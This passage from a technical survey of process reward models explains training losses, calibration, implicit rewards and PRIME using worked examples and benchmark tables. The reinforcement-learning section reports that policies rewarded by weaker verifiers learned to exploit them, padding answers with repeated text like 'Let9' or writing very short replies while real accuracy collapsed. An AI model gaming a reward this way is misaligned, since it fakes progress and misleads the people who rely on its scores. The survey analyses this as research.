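attempts. For C = 0.99, that is 7 attempts at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. On the MATH subset, best-of-64 gave Llama-3.1-8B an accuracy of 64.4%. With calibrated scores setting the number of samples, it reached 62.2% using 36% as many. With uncalibrated scores, the program took about one sample per problem and accuracy fell to 46.7%. The uncalibrated PRM was at a disadvantage here, because it had to score the problem before any steps existed, and its training labels all came after steps.

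*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) replaces the fixed quantiles with a learned mapping from scores to a full distribution of likely values. The mapping provides estimates at any confidence level without retraining. It also prevents a higher quantile from getting a lower value than a lower quantile, which can happen with Park and colleagues' method. The mapping cut ECE by an average of 69.5% on MATH and 51.6% on AIME, compared with 47.1% and 25.2% for quantile regression. The MATH figures include problems used in training.

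It is hard to tell which method is better. For the DeepSeek policy on AIME, Ma and colleagues report an ECE of 0.42 with their mapping and 0.43 with quantile regression, for which Park and colleagues reported 0.07. The two groups' uncalibrated figures also differ (0.77 and 0.51), so their evaluations cannot be equivalent. With another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, the mapping made predictions for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH worse, raising their mean squared error from 0.143 to 0.216.

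*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) trains several reward models on 80% of a vision-language dataset and another network on the remaining 20% to calibrate them. This combination beat quantile regression on every benchmark tested. Temperature scaling and two other simple corrections did worse than both methods on most measures, much as Park and colleagues found in mathematics.

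## Training losses that link the steps

Cross-entropy sums one term per step, and each term depends only on that step's score and label. In the worked example, the term for step 3 is the same whether the PRM scored the sign error in step 2 at 0.10 or 0.90, even though all of step 3 depends on step 2. The PRM's input includes the earlier steps, but its loss doesn't specify how the scores within a solution should relate to each other.

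Some training losses link the steps by ranking them against one another, others by multiplying their probabilities along the solution, and others by pooling them into one prediction about the whole solution.

### Ranking the steps

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, train the Process Q-value Model (PQM). They work out how the values after each step should rank and train the model to produce scores with the same ranking, instead of estimating each value by sampling.

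The argument depends on two assumptions about an ideal policy. The first is that, after a correct prefix, the policy is much more likely to write a correct next step than a wrong one. The second is that it is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct prefix than from a wrong one.

Suppose that, after step 1 of the worked example, this policy writes a correct step 2 with probability 0.9. The value is 0.95 after a correct step 2 and 0.15 after a wrong one. The value before step 2 is the weighted average,

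0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.87.

A correct step therefore raises the value by 0.08, while the sign error lowers it by 0.72. The drop is nine times the rise because the correct step was nine times as likely. Repeating this argument along the solution gives the full ordering, where c₁, c₂, … are the correct steps, w₁, w₂, … are the wrong ones and Q₀ is the value at the start:

… < Q(w₂) < Q(w₁) ≪ Q₀ < Q(c₁) < Q(c₂) < …

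Li and Li checked this on 256 solutions, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a proxy for the ideal policy and 32 completions per step. Values were generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones, and they rose as correct steps accumulated.

The proof's weak point is that it treats all correct steps alike. In Game of 24, valid steps often lead to dead ends, so the ordering would frequently be wrong.

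The loss turns the ordering into a series of contests. Each correct step competes against the correct steps before it and against every wrong step:

L = −(1/|C|) Σₜ log [ exp(Q(cₜ)) / (Σ_{q≤t} exp(Q(c_q)) + Σ_w exp(Q(w) + ζ)) ].

Here |C| is the number of correct steps, and t and q count from 0. Index 0 stands for the start of the solution, whose score is fixed at 0. The margin ζ is added to every wrong step's score, so a correct step has to score well above the wrong ones.

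Suppose the model scores the three steps of the worked example at 1, −3 and −4, which puts them in the right order. Without a margin, the loss term that compares the start with the wrong steps is 0.07, so training barely changes the scores. With a margin of ζ = 2, the term is 0.41, and training keeps lowering the wrong steps' scores.

This loss does not rank the wrong steps against each other, although the theory does. In Math-Shepherd's data, every step after the first error is marked wrong without being checked, and a version of the loss that used the full ordering generally did worse.

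Li and Li trained 7-billion-parameter models on Math-Shepherd and tested them on a 500-problem subset of MATH. The table gives best-of-128 accuracy for three policies. The models in the last row trained on slightly less data.

| Loss | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| PQM, ζ = 2 | 41.2 | 35.0 | 51.4 |
| PQM, ζ = 4 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 47.8 |
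| PQM, no margin | 36.4 | 28.0 | 46.6 |

The paper's introduction quotes the rise from 39.8% to 51.4%, which is the most favourable comparison. The rise is that large partly because the baseline's accuracy on Llama's solutions fell from 43.6% to 39.8% as N grew from 8 to 128. With ζ = 4 throughout, the gains are 2.6, 2.0 and 8.0 points. More surprisingly, the last row shows that ranking without a margin did worse than cross-entropy for two of the three policies, so most of the benefit seems to come from forcing a wide gap between correct and wrong steps.

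In one of Li and Li's examples, a solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 loses a minus sign in step 4. The cross-entropy PRM's score falls from 0.85 to 0.63 at that step, while PQM's score, converted to the same scale, falls from 0.48 to 0.004.

With a cut-off of 0.5, though, both models would misplace the error. The cross-entropy PRM would place it at step 6, and PQM would place it at step 1 because it scored all the correct steps slightly below 0.5. In theory, those steps should score above 0.5, the converted score of the starting point. PQM had learned the large drop but not the whole ordering, and it needs its own cut-off.

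### Multiplying the chances of a first error

Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), from Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changes what the model predicts. For each step t, it outputs h(t), the probability that this step is the first error, given that all the earlier steps were correct. The chain rule of probability then gives the chance that the solution is still sound after step t:

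S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Suppose the model outputs 0.05, 0.60 and 0.10 on the worked example.

| Step | h(t) | Chance the solution is still sound | Chance the first error is here | Reward, log(1 − h(t)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: double the first equation | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2: subtract, with the sign error | 0.60 | 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 | −0.92 |
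| 3: substitute and finish | 0.10 | 0.38 × 0.90 = 0.34 | 0.38 × 0.10 = 0.04 | −0.11 |

This handles step 3 well. Its h is low because the substitution would be fine if step 2 were right, but the running score stays low because step 2 is probably wrong. However, the running score can never rise, so a solution that corrects its own mistake gets no credit for doing so. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* criticises existing PRMs, including CRM, for not modelling flexible moves between states of reasoning.

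The training loss depends on the final answer. For a solution with T steps and a right answer, the loss is −log S(T). For a solution that ends wrongly and has its first error at step z, it has two terms:

−log(1 − S(T)) − log[h(z) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(z − 1))].

The first term trains the model to detect that a solution contains an error, and the second to locate it. In the worked example, if the error is labeled at step 2, the terms are −log 0.66 = 0.42 and −log 0.57 = 0.56.

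The second term is ordinary cross-entropy on steps 1 and 2, with scores of 0.95 and 0.40 and labels of 1 and 0. This is because the log of a product is a sum, so −log(0.95 × 0.60) equals −log 0.95 − log 0.60. Developers who delete every step after the first error, as the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM team did, already use this term, apart from any averaging over steps. Gadetsky and colleagues likewise describe the usual training of a PRM as maximising the likelihood of the first error's position. The new parts of CRM are the term for the final outcome and the rule for turning the outputs into scores and rewards.

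CRM also learns the errors in its training labels. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained it on Math-Shepherd, whose hard labels can mark the first error too late, as in the earlier example where they marked it at step 3 instead of step 2.

### CRM in selection and search

CRM has only a small advantage in choosing among complete solutions. With verifiers built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, best-of-128 accuracy on the MATH subset was 56.6% for CRM, 55.8% for PQM and 54.6% for a cross-entropy PRM. CRM scored each solution by S(T), while the other two used its worst step, so the verifiers differed in scoring rule as well as loss.

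CRM did better at guiding a search. With verifiers built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 candidates, search reached 64.1% with CRM, 61.1% with PQM and 60.1% with the cross-entropy PRM. On problems from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, it reached 48.4%, 43.3% and 43.8%, respectively. With verifiers built on Llama 3.1, neither CRM nor PQM was consistently better.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues attribute this to S(t) having the same meaning in every solution, whereas adding a constant to all of PQM's scores within a solution wouldn't change their order. They are only partly right. PQM's loss fixes the starting score at 0, so adding a constant would change the loss. But PQM's scores still can't be compared across problems, because every problem starts at 0 however hard it is. This matters less for best-of-N and guided search, which compare solutions to the same problem.

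### CRM in reinforcement learning

The difference was larger when the verifiers supplied the rewards for training a policy. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems. Their main comparison used no answer key, so the policy could raise its reward either by solving problems or by exploiting flaws in the verifier.

Under the cross-entropy PRM and PQM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy on MATH collapsed early in training. The policy had learned to write long, repetitive text. One response to a question about an arithmetic sequence began sensibly but ended with "Let9" repeated over many lines. Under CRM, accuracy improved and the text did not degenerate. The policy also used phrases such as "wait" and "let's check" more often, though counting phrases is a crude measure of whether a model checks its work.

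The table gives accuracy with one attempt per problem.

| Source of reward | MATH subset | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy PRM | 71.6 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 10.0 |
| PQM | 72.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 13.3 |
| CRM | 77.8 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 43.3 |
| Answer key only | 76.2 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 30.0 |
| CRM and answer key | 80.4 | 43.0 | 42.1 | 33.3 |

The figures in the first two rows presumably come from before the collapse. CRM beats the answer key by between one and two points on the three larger tests. Its 13-point lead on AIME 2024 is four problems out of 30, and adding the answer key to CRM lowered that score, so the lead is probably mostly noise. Still, it is a strong result for a reward model to match the answer key without having access to one.

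Part of the reason may be how the rewards add up. Summing a cross-entropy PRM's scores can reward padding, just as summing values does. CRM's rewards are never positive, so repeating a line cannot raise their total. That total is the log of the final S. In the worked example, −0.05, −0.92 and −0.11 add up to about log 0.34.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang, Shan and colleagues also trained a policy on the log of the cross-entropy PRM's scores, which is never positive either. That policy still exploited the reward, this time by writing very short responses, and scored 71.4% on MATH. Replacing CRM's log(1 − h) with 1 − h also gave 71.4%.

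One possible explanation is that a cross-entropy PRM trained on Math-Shepherd gives a low score to every step after an error. A reward that uses the log of each score then penalizes the same mistake again at each later step, whereas CRM penalizes it once. A policy can avoid the repeated penalties by writing fewer steps. The experiments do not test this explanation, and they use only one starting policy.

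### Assigning blame from final answers alone

CRM depends heavily on labels marking the first error. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues removed the loss term that uses these labels and trained only on final outcomes, best-of-128 accuracy fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the 44.8% from majority voting. Restoring the term for a tenth of the data raised accuracy to 47.6%, and restoring it for half the data raised accuracy to 55.0%.

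*The Weakest Link Tells It All* aims to train a process reward model without step labels. Its method, learnable credit assignment (LCA), assumes that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. The model predicts pₜ, the probability that the prefix ending at step t contains an error. A solution counts as wrong if any of its prefixes contains an error, and its training label depends only on the final answer.

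This makes the task multiple instance learning, in which only groups of items have labels. For instance, a label might indicate that a tissue slide contains a tumour but not where the tumour is. The obvious approach is to use the highest pₜ as the prediction for the whole solution.

A PRM trained this way quickly turned into an ORM. It predicted almost no chance of error until the last step, where the prediction jumped. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so the model can achieve a low loss by judging only that prefix.

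LCA replaces the maximum with a weighted average that favours the most suspicious prefixes:

prediction = Σₜ wₜ pₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

The temperature α controls how concentrated the weights are. As it approaches 0, the average becomes the maximum, and as it grows, the average becomes the ordinary mean. The next table compares a model that detects the sign error in step 2 with one that detects it only at the end. The solution is labeled wrong, so the loss is −log(prediction).

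| Model's predictions | Loss with the maximum | Loss with LCA, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices at step 2: 0.05, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Waits until step 3: 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.68 |

The maximum doesn't distinguish the two models, but LCA rewards the one that detects the error early. During training, LCA pushes each prefix of a wrong solution towards "error" in proportion to its weight, so the prefixes that the model already rates as likely errors get the largest push. LCA treats the weights as constants when computing the update, because otherwise an early wrong guess about where the error is would reinforce itself. In one experiment, treating the weights as constants raised the average ProcessBench F1 from 62.5 to 64.3.

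The loss keeps the model from also marking step 1 as wrong because correct opening steps also occur in solutions that end correctly, where the loss lowers their error predictions. The paper proves that the best possible model labels every prefix correctly if correct prefixes appear often enough in solutions that end correctly and α is small enough. Like OVM's proof about value, this does not guarantee good results on real data, where long prefixes rarely recur.

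The main experiments use α = 1, which does not fit the theory well. Perfect predictions of 0, 1 and 1 for the worked example would give a pooled prediction of only 0.84, so the loss would still push the model towards marking step 1 as wrong. With α = 0.2, the pooled prediction would be above 0.99. The researchers chose α = 1 because it gave the highest F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. Higher values improved results on the two olympiad-level parts and worsened them on GSM8K.

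### How well LCA finds first errors

The table shows ProcessBench F1 for three PRMs from the LCA paper, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. All three were trained on Math-Shepherd's solutions, but LCA did not use the step labels.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Monte Carlo labels | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| PQM, Monte Carlo labels | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
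| LCA, final answers only | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |

LCA has the best average without sampling any completions, but PQM beats it on the two hardest parts. On Omni-MATH, LCA passes 84.6% of the correct solutions but locates only 11.3% of the errors. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the base, LCA's lead over PQM is larger, at 37.6 to 30.2. LCA also scores highest in best-of-N, averaging 55.2% across three policies and three values of N, compared with 53.8% for cross-entropy and 52.0% for PQM.

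LCA did far better on different data. The training set was 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, with each solution's step labels replaced by a single label for whether people had found any error in it. A PRM based on Qwen3-4B averaged 64.3, close to the score of the same model trained on all the step labels. People still had to read the steps to produce the single labels, so this isn't learning from final answers.

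Final answers are a noisier guide because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. To measure the effect of this noise, the researchers replaced up to a fifth of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labelled correct. The average fell only to 62.0, so this noise seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between 64.3 and 40.2. The base model and PRM800K's carefully selected mistakes may matter more.

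LCA's assumption holds only if no later step repairs an error. These tests therefore apply to reasoning that runs straight from start to finish.

### Different losses on the same labels

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* tests the loss more cleanly. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM with cross-entropy, squared error and PQM's ranking loss, first on Monte Carlo labels and then on their own CPMI labels. CPMI measures how a step shifts a model's probability of the right answer relative to wrong ones. They chose the cut-offs that gave each PRM its best F1, so the ranking loss had no advantage from tuning.

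| Labels | Loss | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench | Best-of-8 on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| Monte Carlo | Squared error | 31.0 | 43.1 | 45.4 |
| Monte Carlo | Ranking | 37.9 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| CPMI | Cross-entropy | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 |
| CPMI | Squared error | 35.5 | 59.9 | 47.2 |
| CPMI | Ranking | 35.6 | 56.7 | 46.2 |

Ranking with Monte Carlo labels gave the best ProcessBench score of the six. Its 10-point gain over cross-entropy nearly matches the gain in the LCA researchers' experiment, where PQM scored 38.1 and cross-entropy 27.8. In both studies, ranking slightly lowered best-of-N accuracy. So ranking appears to help a PRM more with finding the first error in a solution than with choosing between solutions, although Li and Li's own results show gains in choosing too.

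The lead did not hold on PRMBench. With Monte Carlo labels, ranking still scored highest of the three losses, but its 45.4 is below the 50 expected from random guessing, and every PRM trained on CPMI labels scored at least 11 points higher. PRMBench also tests steps after the first error and faults such as redundancy, where the choice of labels mattered much more than the choice of loss.

With CPMI labels, ranking barely helped on ProcessBench and did worst on the other two tests. A possible reason is that CPMI already corrects for much of the effect of problem difficulty, which leaves ranking less to correct. Monte Carlo labels are low for every step of a hard problem, including the correct ones, and ranking would largely remove that distortion by comparing steps within one solution. CPMI removes much of it by subtracting the model's log-probability of each answer given only the text before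 the step. The paper does not test this explanation, and all six PRMs share one base model and one set of 80,000 solutions.

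## Step scores from outcome-trained and preference-trained models

LCA avoids step labels by changing a classifier's loss. An implicit process reward also avoids them, but it changes the score itself, comparing how likely two language models are to write a given step. Developers can train it on final answers or on pairs of better and worse solutions.

### The log-ratio reward

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed while they train the other. They define the reward of a solution y to a problem x as

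r(y) = β log [πθ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here πθ(y | x) is the probability that the trained copy would write exactly that solution, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference, and β is a constant set to 0.05. The reward is positive if training has made the solution more likely.

With outcome labels, the loss is binary cross-entropy, and the predicted probability that the answer is right is σ(r(y)), where σ is the sigmoid. Preference training pairs each right solution y₊ with a wrong solution y₋ to the same problem and uses the loss −log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)). This is the loss used in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training chatbots on human preferences.

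A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The reward therefore splits into one term per token, and a step's score is the sum of the terms for its tokens. If a step has a log-probability of −4 under the trained model and −6 under the reference, its score is 0.05 × (−4 + 6) = 0.1. The next table gives the step scores for the worked example, calculated from invented log-probabilities.

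| Step | Trained model | Reference | Step score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: double the first equation | −4 | −6 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2: subtract, with the sign error | −9 | −5 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| 3: substitute and finish | −5 | −5 | 0 | −0.10 |

Yuan and colleagues interpret the running total as the prefix's value and each step's score as the progress made in that step. The loss uses only the final total, −0.10.

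### The running total as a soft value

They justify this reading with a theorem. Write qₜ for the running total after step t. Then

qₜ = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

where E is the average over all the ways the reference might complete the solution from that point. This log-average-exponential is called a soft value. It lies between the ordinary average of r over the completions and its maximum, moving towards the average when β is large and towards the maximum when β is small.

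To prove this, we start from the definition of r(y), which makes exp(r(y)/β) the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole solution. That ratio is the ratio for the prefix times the ratio for the rest. The prefix's ratio is the same for every completion. The ratio for the rest averages to 1 over completions sampled from the reference model, because weighting πθ/π_ref by π_ref leaves πθ, and the trained model's probabilities add up to 1. The average of exp(r(y)/β) is therefore the prefix's ratio, and β times the log of that ratio is the running total.

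The theorem assumes only that both models generate text from left to right and that the reference model gives some probability to anything the trained model might generate. It holds for any two such models, including models never trained to judge mathematics, so it can't show that the scores are accurate. The running total is a soft value of the trained model's own reward r, and it tracks the chance of a correct answer only if r is accurate across the completions the reference model might generate.

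Yuan and colleagues argue that a soft value could be more accurate than Monte Carlo labels, because hard Monte Carlo labels overestimate value and soft ones can underestimate it on difficult problems. But their bounds concern the model's own reward, so they don't establish that the soft value is more accurate.

The formula also limits the values the reward can take. Before the first step, the running total is 0 for every problem, so the soft value of r over all the reference model's solutions must be 0. If the reference model solves a problem half the time and every right solution gets the same reward, that reward can be at most 0.05 × log 2 = 0.035, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.51. Training can push the reward for wrong solutions down without limit. The reward can still rank solutions correctly, but it would be a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is right.

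### Estimating a soft value by sampling

One can also compute a soft value from real outcomes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, sample 16 completions from each step, as for an ordinary Monte Carlo label. If a share p of them are right, the label is

(1/η) log(p × exp(η) + 1 − p),

where η plays the role of 1/β. The table shows how η moves the label between the soft and hard versions.

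| Right completions | Soft label | η = 2 | η = 10 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 4 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 1 of 16 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0 of 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ER-PRM is a classifier trained on these labels. It picked solutions slightly better than classifiers trained on soft or hard labels, with gains of about 1% on GSM8K and 2–3% on MATH. Fine-tuning a Mistral policy on the solutions that each PRM ranked highest raised its MATH accuracy from 28.6% to 32.5% with ER-PRM, 31.5% with hard labels and 30.4% with soft labels.

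Part of this advantage probably comes from tuning. Soft and hard labels are the two ends of the range of η, and the researchers tried seven values in between. The best value was 1 or 2 for MATH and 15 for GSM8K, so developers would have to tune η again for new problems. ER-PRM also needs as many completions as any other Monte Carlo method, while an implicit PRM needs none beyond the solutions it trains on.

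### Choosing solutions with an implicit PRM

Yuan and colleagues trained implicit PRMs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems. Besides cross-entropy and DPO, they tried NCA and KTO, two other losses from preference training. They scored each solution by its lowest step score. The table gives best-of-N accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH, averaged over three policies and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

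| Scoring method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 50.4 |
| Implicit PRM, NCA | 49.4 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 48.4 |
| Implicit PRM, KTO | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd method, same problems and solutions | 47.8 |
| Log-probabilities of the untrained Llama model | 45.8 |

The baseline in the last row, an untrained model's log-probabilities, did as well as the KTO version and only 4.6 points worse than the best version. When used alone, the cross-entropy and KTO versions did worse than majority voting, but using their scores to weight the votes beat plain voting.

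The main advantage was that collecting the data and training the PRM took less computation. The Math-Shepherd method needed 38.8 times as much as the cross-entropy version. Some of this saving is lost when the PRM is used, because scoring a solution requires running both the trained model and the reference. Generating and scoring solutions together took about 50% more GPU time than with an ordinary PRM when the policy was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and 10% more with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Yuan and colleagues found that they could often drop the reference without losing accuracy, perhaps because it already gave good steps high probabilities and subtracting them made the scores less informative.

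Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't help either. Yuan and colleagues caution that the labels were noisy and that their way of using them may not have been the best.

### Which step gets the blame

Best-of-N doesn't test whether an implicit PRM identifies the right step. Suppose a second model scores the worked example's steps at +0.10, 0 and −0.20. It penalizes the substitution instead of the sign error, but its total is also −0.10, so neither training loss distinguishes the two models on this solution. The theorem doesn't determine which model is right, because each model's running totals are soft values of its own reward. Other solutions that share the same steps would help distinguish the models, but long prefixes rarely recur.

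The ProcessBench results suggest this is a real problem. EurusPRM, an implicit PRM from an overlapping group of researchers, has an average F1 of about 31, far below the 56.5 of the Qwen classifier trained on PRM800K. That comparison puts the log-ratio at a disadvantage because the classifier learned from human step labels. Classifiers trained on Math-Shepherd's labels score about the same as EurusPRM. But LCA reached 40.2 from final answers alone, so the lack of step labels can't fully explain EurusPRM's low score.

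*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the log-ratio but trains it to predict the final outcome at every token instead of only at the end. Its model, IPVRM (implicit prefix-value reward model), makes each prediction by dividing the log-ratio's running total by the number of tokens so far. Yu and colleagues' OVM has the same training target but uses an output layer instead of a log-ratio.

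| Base model | ProcessBench F1, implicit PRM | ProcessBench F1, IPVRM | Best-of-N, implicit PRM | Best-of-N, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |

For three of the four models, error detection improved a lot but selection barely improved, as one would expect if the original training got the total scores roughly right but attributed errors to the wrong steps. The largest model had the smallest gain in F1. In another test of the two smallest models, giving early tokens more weight in the loss improved ProcessBench scores, while giving late tokens more weight improved best-of-N.

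Gao and colleagues point to a second possible cause. Each step in their training solutions had a tag such as ASSESS or VERIFY, while ProcessBench solutions have none. An implicit PRM might have learned which formatting goes with success.

### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied this kind of failure in models that score whole responses. They compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which, like Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, use an added output layer. Both types can have the same base model, training data and loss, but earlier studies had found that implicit models generalise worse.

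Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to check answers without learning to solve the problems. This counts against one proposed explanation, which was that an implicit model seemed to have to learn both, because raising a right answer's reward means raising its probability. For the model to score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ, its total probability of writing a right answer never has to grow by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = 0.05 and a margin of 0.1, that factor is 7.4, so a model that almost never solves a problem can learn to check answers to it without becoming much more likely to solve it.

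They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. An implicit model with 1 billion parameters told valid routes from invalid ones on new networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but produced no valid routes. Yuan and colleagues' results also fit this. Their DPO version was the best at choosing solutions, but its own accuracy at solving MATH problems fell from 45.2% to 25.8% during training.

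Razin and colleagues base their own explanation on how one training update changes the rewards of other responses. In an explicit model, the effect depends mainly on how similar the responses' hidden states are, and two phrasings of one idea tend to have similar ones. In an implicit model, the effect depends much more on the specific tokens, so raising the reward of "x = −1" may leave the reward of "x equals negative one" unchanged or even lower it.

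To check this, they trained explicit and implicit models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chatbot preferences, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Explicit models usually did better on the original test set and on versions with paraphrased or translated responses. On mathematics and code, implicit models did as well or better.

These experiments didn't score individual steps, so they are only indirect evidence about PRMs. They suggest that an implicit PRM is most likely to fail when a different policy writes the solutions in another style, as in ProcessBench. They give no reason to expect it to fail on unfamiliar mathematics in a familiar style.

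### PRIME: updating the rewards during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the PRM can keep learning from the policy's latest solutions, so differences in style matter less. An implicit PRM can be updated this way with only the final-answer labels that the training run already collects, while an ordinary PRM would need new step labels for every batch.

PRIME, from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, starts with three copies of one fine-tuned model: the policy, the implicit PRM and the fixed reference. Each round of training then goes as follows:

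- The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the final answers.
- The program drops problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
- The implicit PRM scores every token, then trains on the final-answer labels with cross-entropy.
- The policy trains on a signal that combines the token scores with the final outcomes.

The outcome part of the signal is a solution's reward minus the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem. If two of four solutions are right, each right one gets 1 − 1/3 = +0.67 and each wrong one gets 0 − 2/3 = −0.67. The process part subtracts the average reward of the other solutions from each token's implicit reward, then adds up the results from a given token to the end of the solution.

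Cui and colleagues tested PRIME on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaging accuracy over seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. The starting model scored 28.8%. After 240 training steps, the model trained only on outcomes scored 36.9% and the PRIME model scored 41.0%, rising to 43.9% after 592 steps. The 15.1-point gain in the abstract is measured from the starting model, so a large part of it comes from reinforcement learning in general. The token scores account for about 4 points at 240 steps. PRIME also needed 2.5 times fewer samples than outcome-only training to reach the same training reward.

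Updating the PRM during training was essential. A PRM that began as a copy of the starting policy worked better than EurusPRM, which had already been trained on many other solutions. This supports the idea that an implicit PRM works best on text from the policy whose outputs it is currently training on.

The gains were less consistent in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

| Starting model | Outcomes only | PRIME | Outcomes and IPVRM |
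|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

PRIME added less than a point for the Qwen models and slightly hurt the Llama models. IPVRM's better step scores gave larger gains for the Qwen models, which is some evidence that identifying faulty steps accurately matters in training. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to agents by training the implicit PRM on pairs of better and worse attempts at the same task, because, according to the paper, PRIME is limited to tasks with right-or-wrong outcomes.

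### Reading scores from an already trained policy

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) skips reward training. Many developers already release versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, and the paper uses the log-ratio of the two versions' probabilities as a step score, which it calls the progress advantage.

The argument assumes that reinforcement learning maximised the expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the reference. In any situation s, the ideal policy then chooses action a with probability

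π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/β],

where Q(s, a) is the value after taking the action and V(s) is the soft value before it. Rearranging gives β log(π*/π_ref) = Q − V, which is progress measured from a soft value.

Suppose that after step 1 of the worked example, the reference model is equally likely to subtract correctly or make the sign error. If the value is 0.8 after the correct subtraction and 0.2 after the error, and β is 0.5, then the soft value before either step is 0.59. The ideal policy subtracts correctly with probability 0.77. The correct step scores +0.21 and the sign error scores −0.39.

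The result also holds when the agent's environment is partly random, for example when a customer may reply in different ways. The log-ratio still recovers the advantage, because Q averages over the possible replies. It no longer recovers the reward itself, because the reply also changes the agent's prospects.

Real policies may be far from ideal, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can rarely check whether they are. Many developers also limit drift by clipping each update instead of using a penalty. For clipping, the paper proves only that the policy stays close to the reference if the ratio of their probabilities stays near 1, which doesn't show that the log-ratio equals progress.

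They tested the score by having agents attempt each task eight times and choosing the attempt with the highest score. The table gives success rates for Qwen3.5-9B on benchmarks for tool calling (BFCL), online shopping (WebShop), general tool use (AgentDojo) and airline customer service (τ²-Airline).

| Method | BFCL | WebShop | AgentDojo | τ²-Airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight attempts | 38.5 | 26.4 | 89.0 | 64.8 | 54.7 |
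| One attempt without random sampling | 42.5 | 21.0 | 94.8 | 60.0 | 54.6 |
| ThinkPRM-14B, a trained PRM | 40.0 | 33.0 | 88.7 | 58.0 | 54.9 |
| Progress advantage | 42.5 | 42.0 | 91.8 | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| Ceiling | 48.0 | 49.0 | 94.8 | 78.0 | 67.5 |

The gains come from the shopping and airline service benchmarks. On the other two, choosing among eight attempts was no better than a single attempt made without random sampling. Oh and colleagues also picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, which favours their method, though they report that it still beat the alternatives with a single fixed rule.

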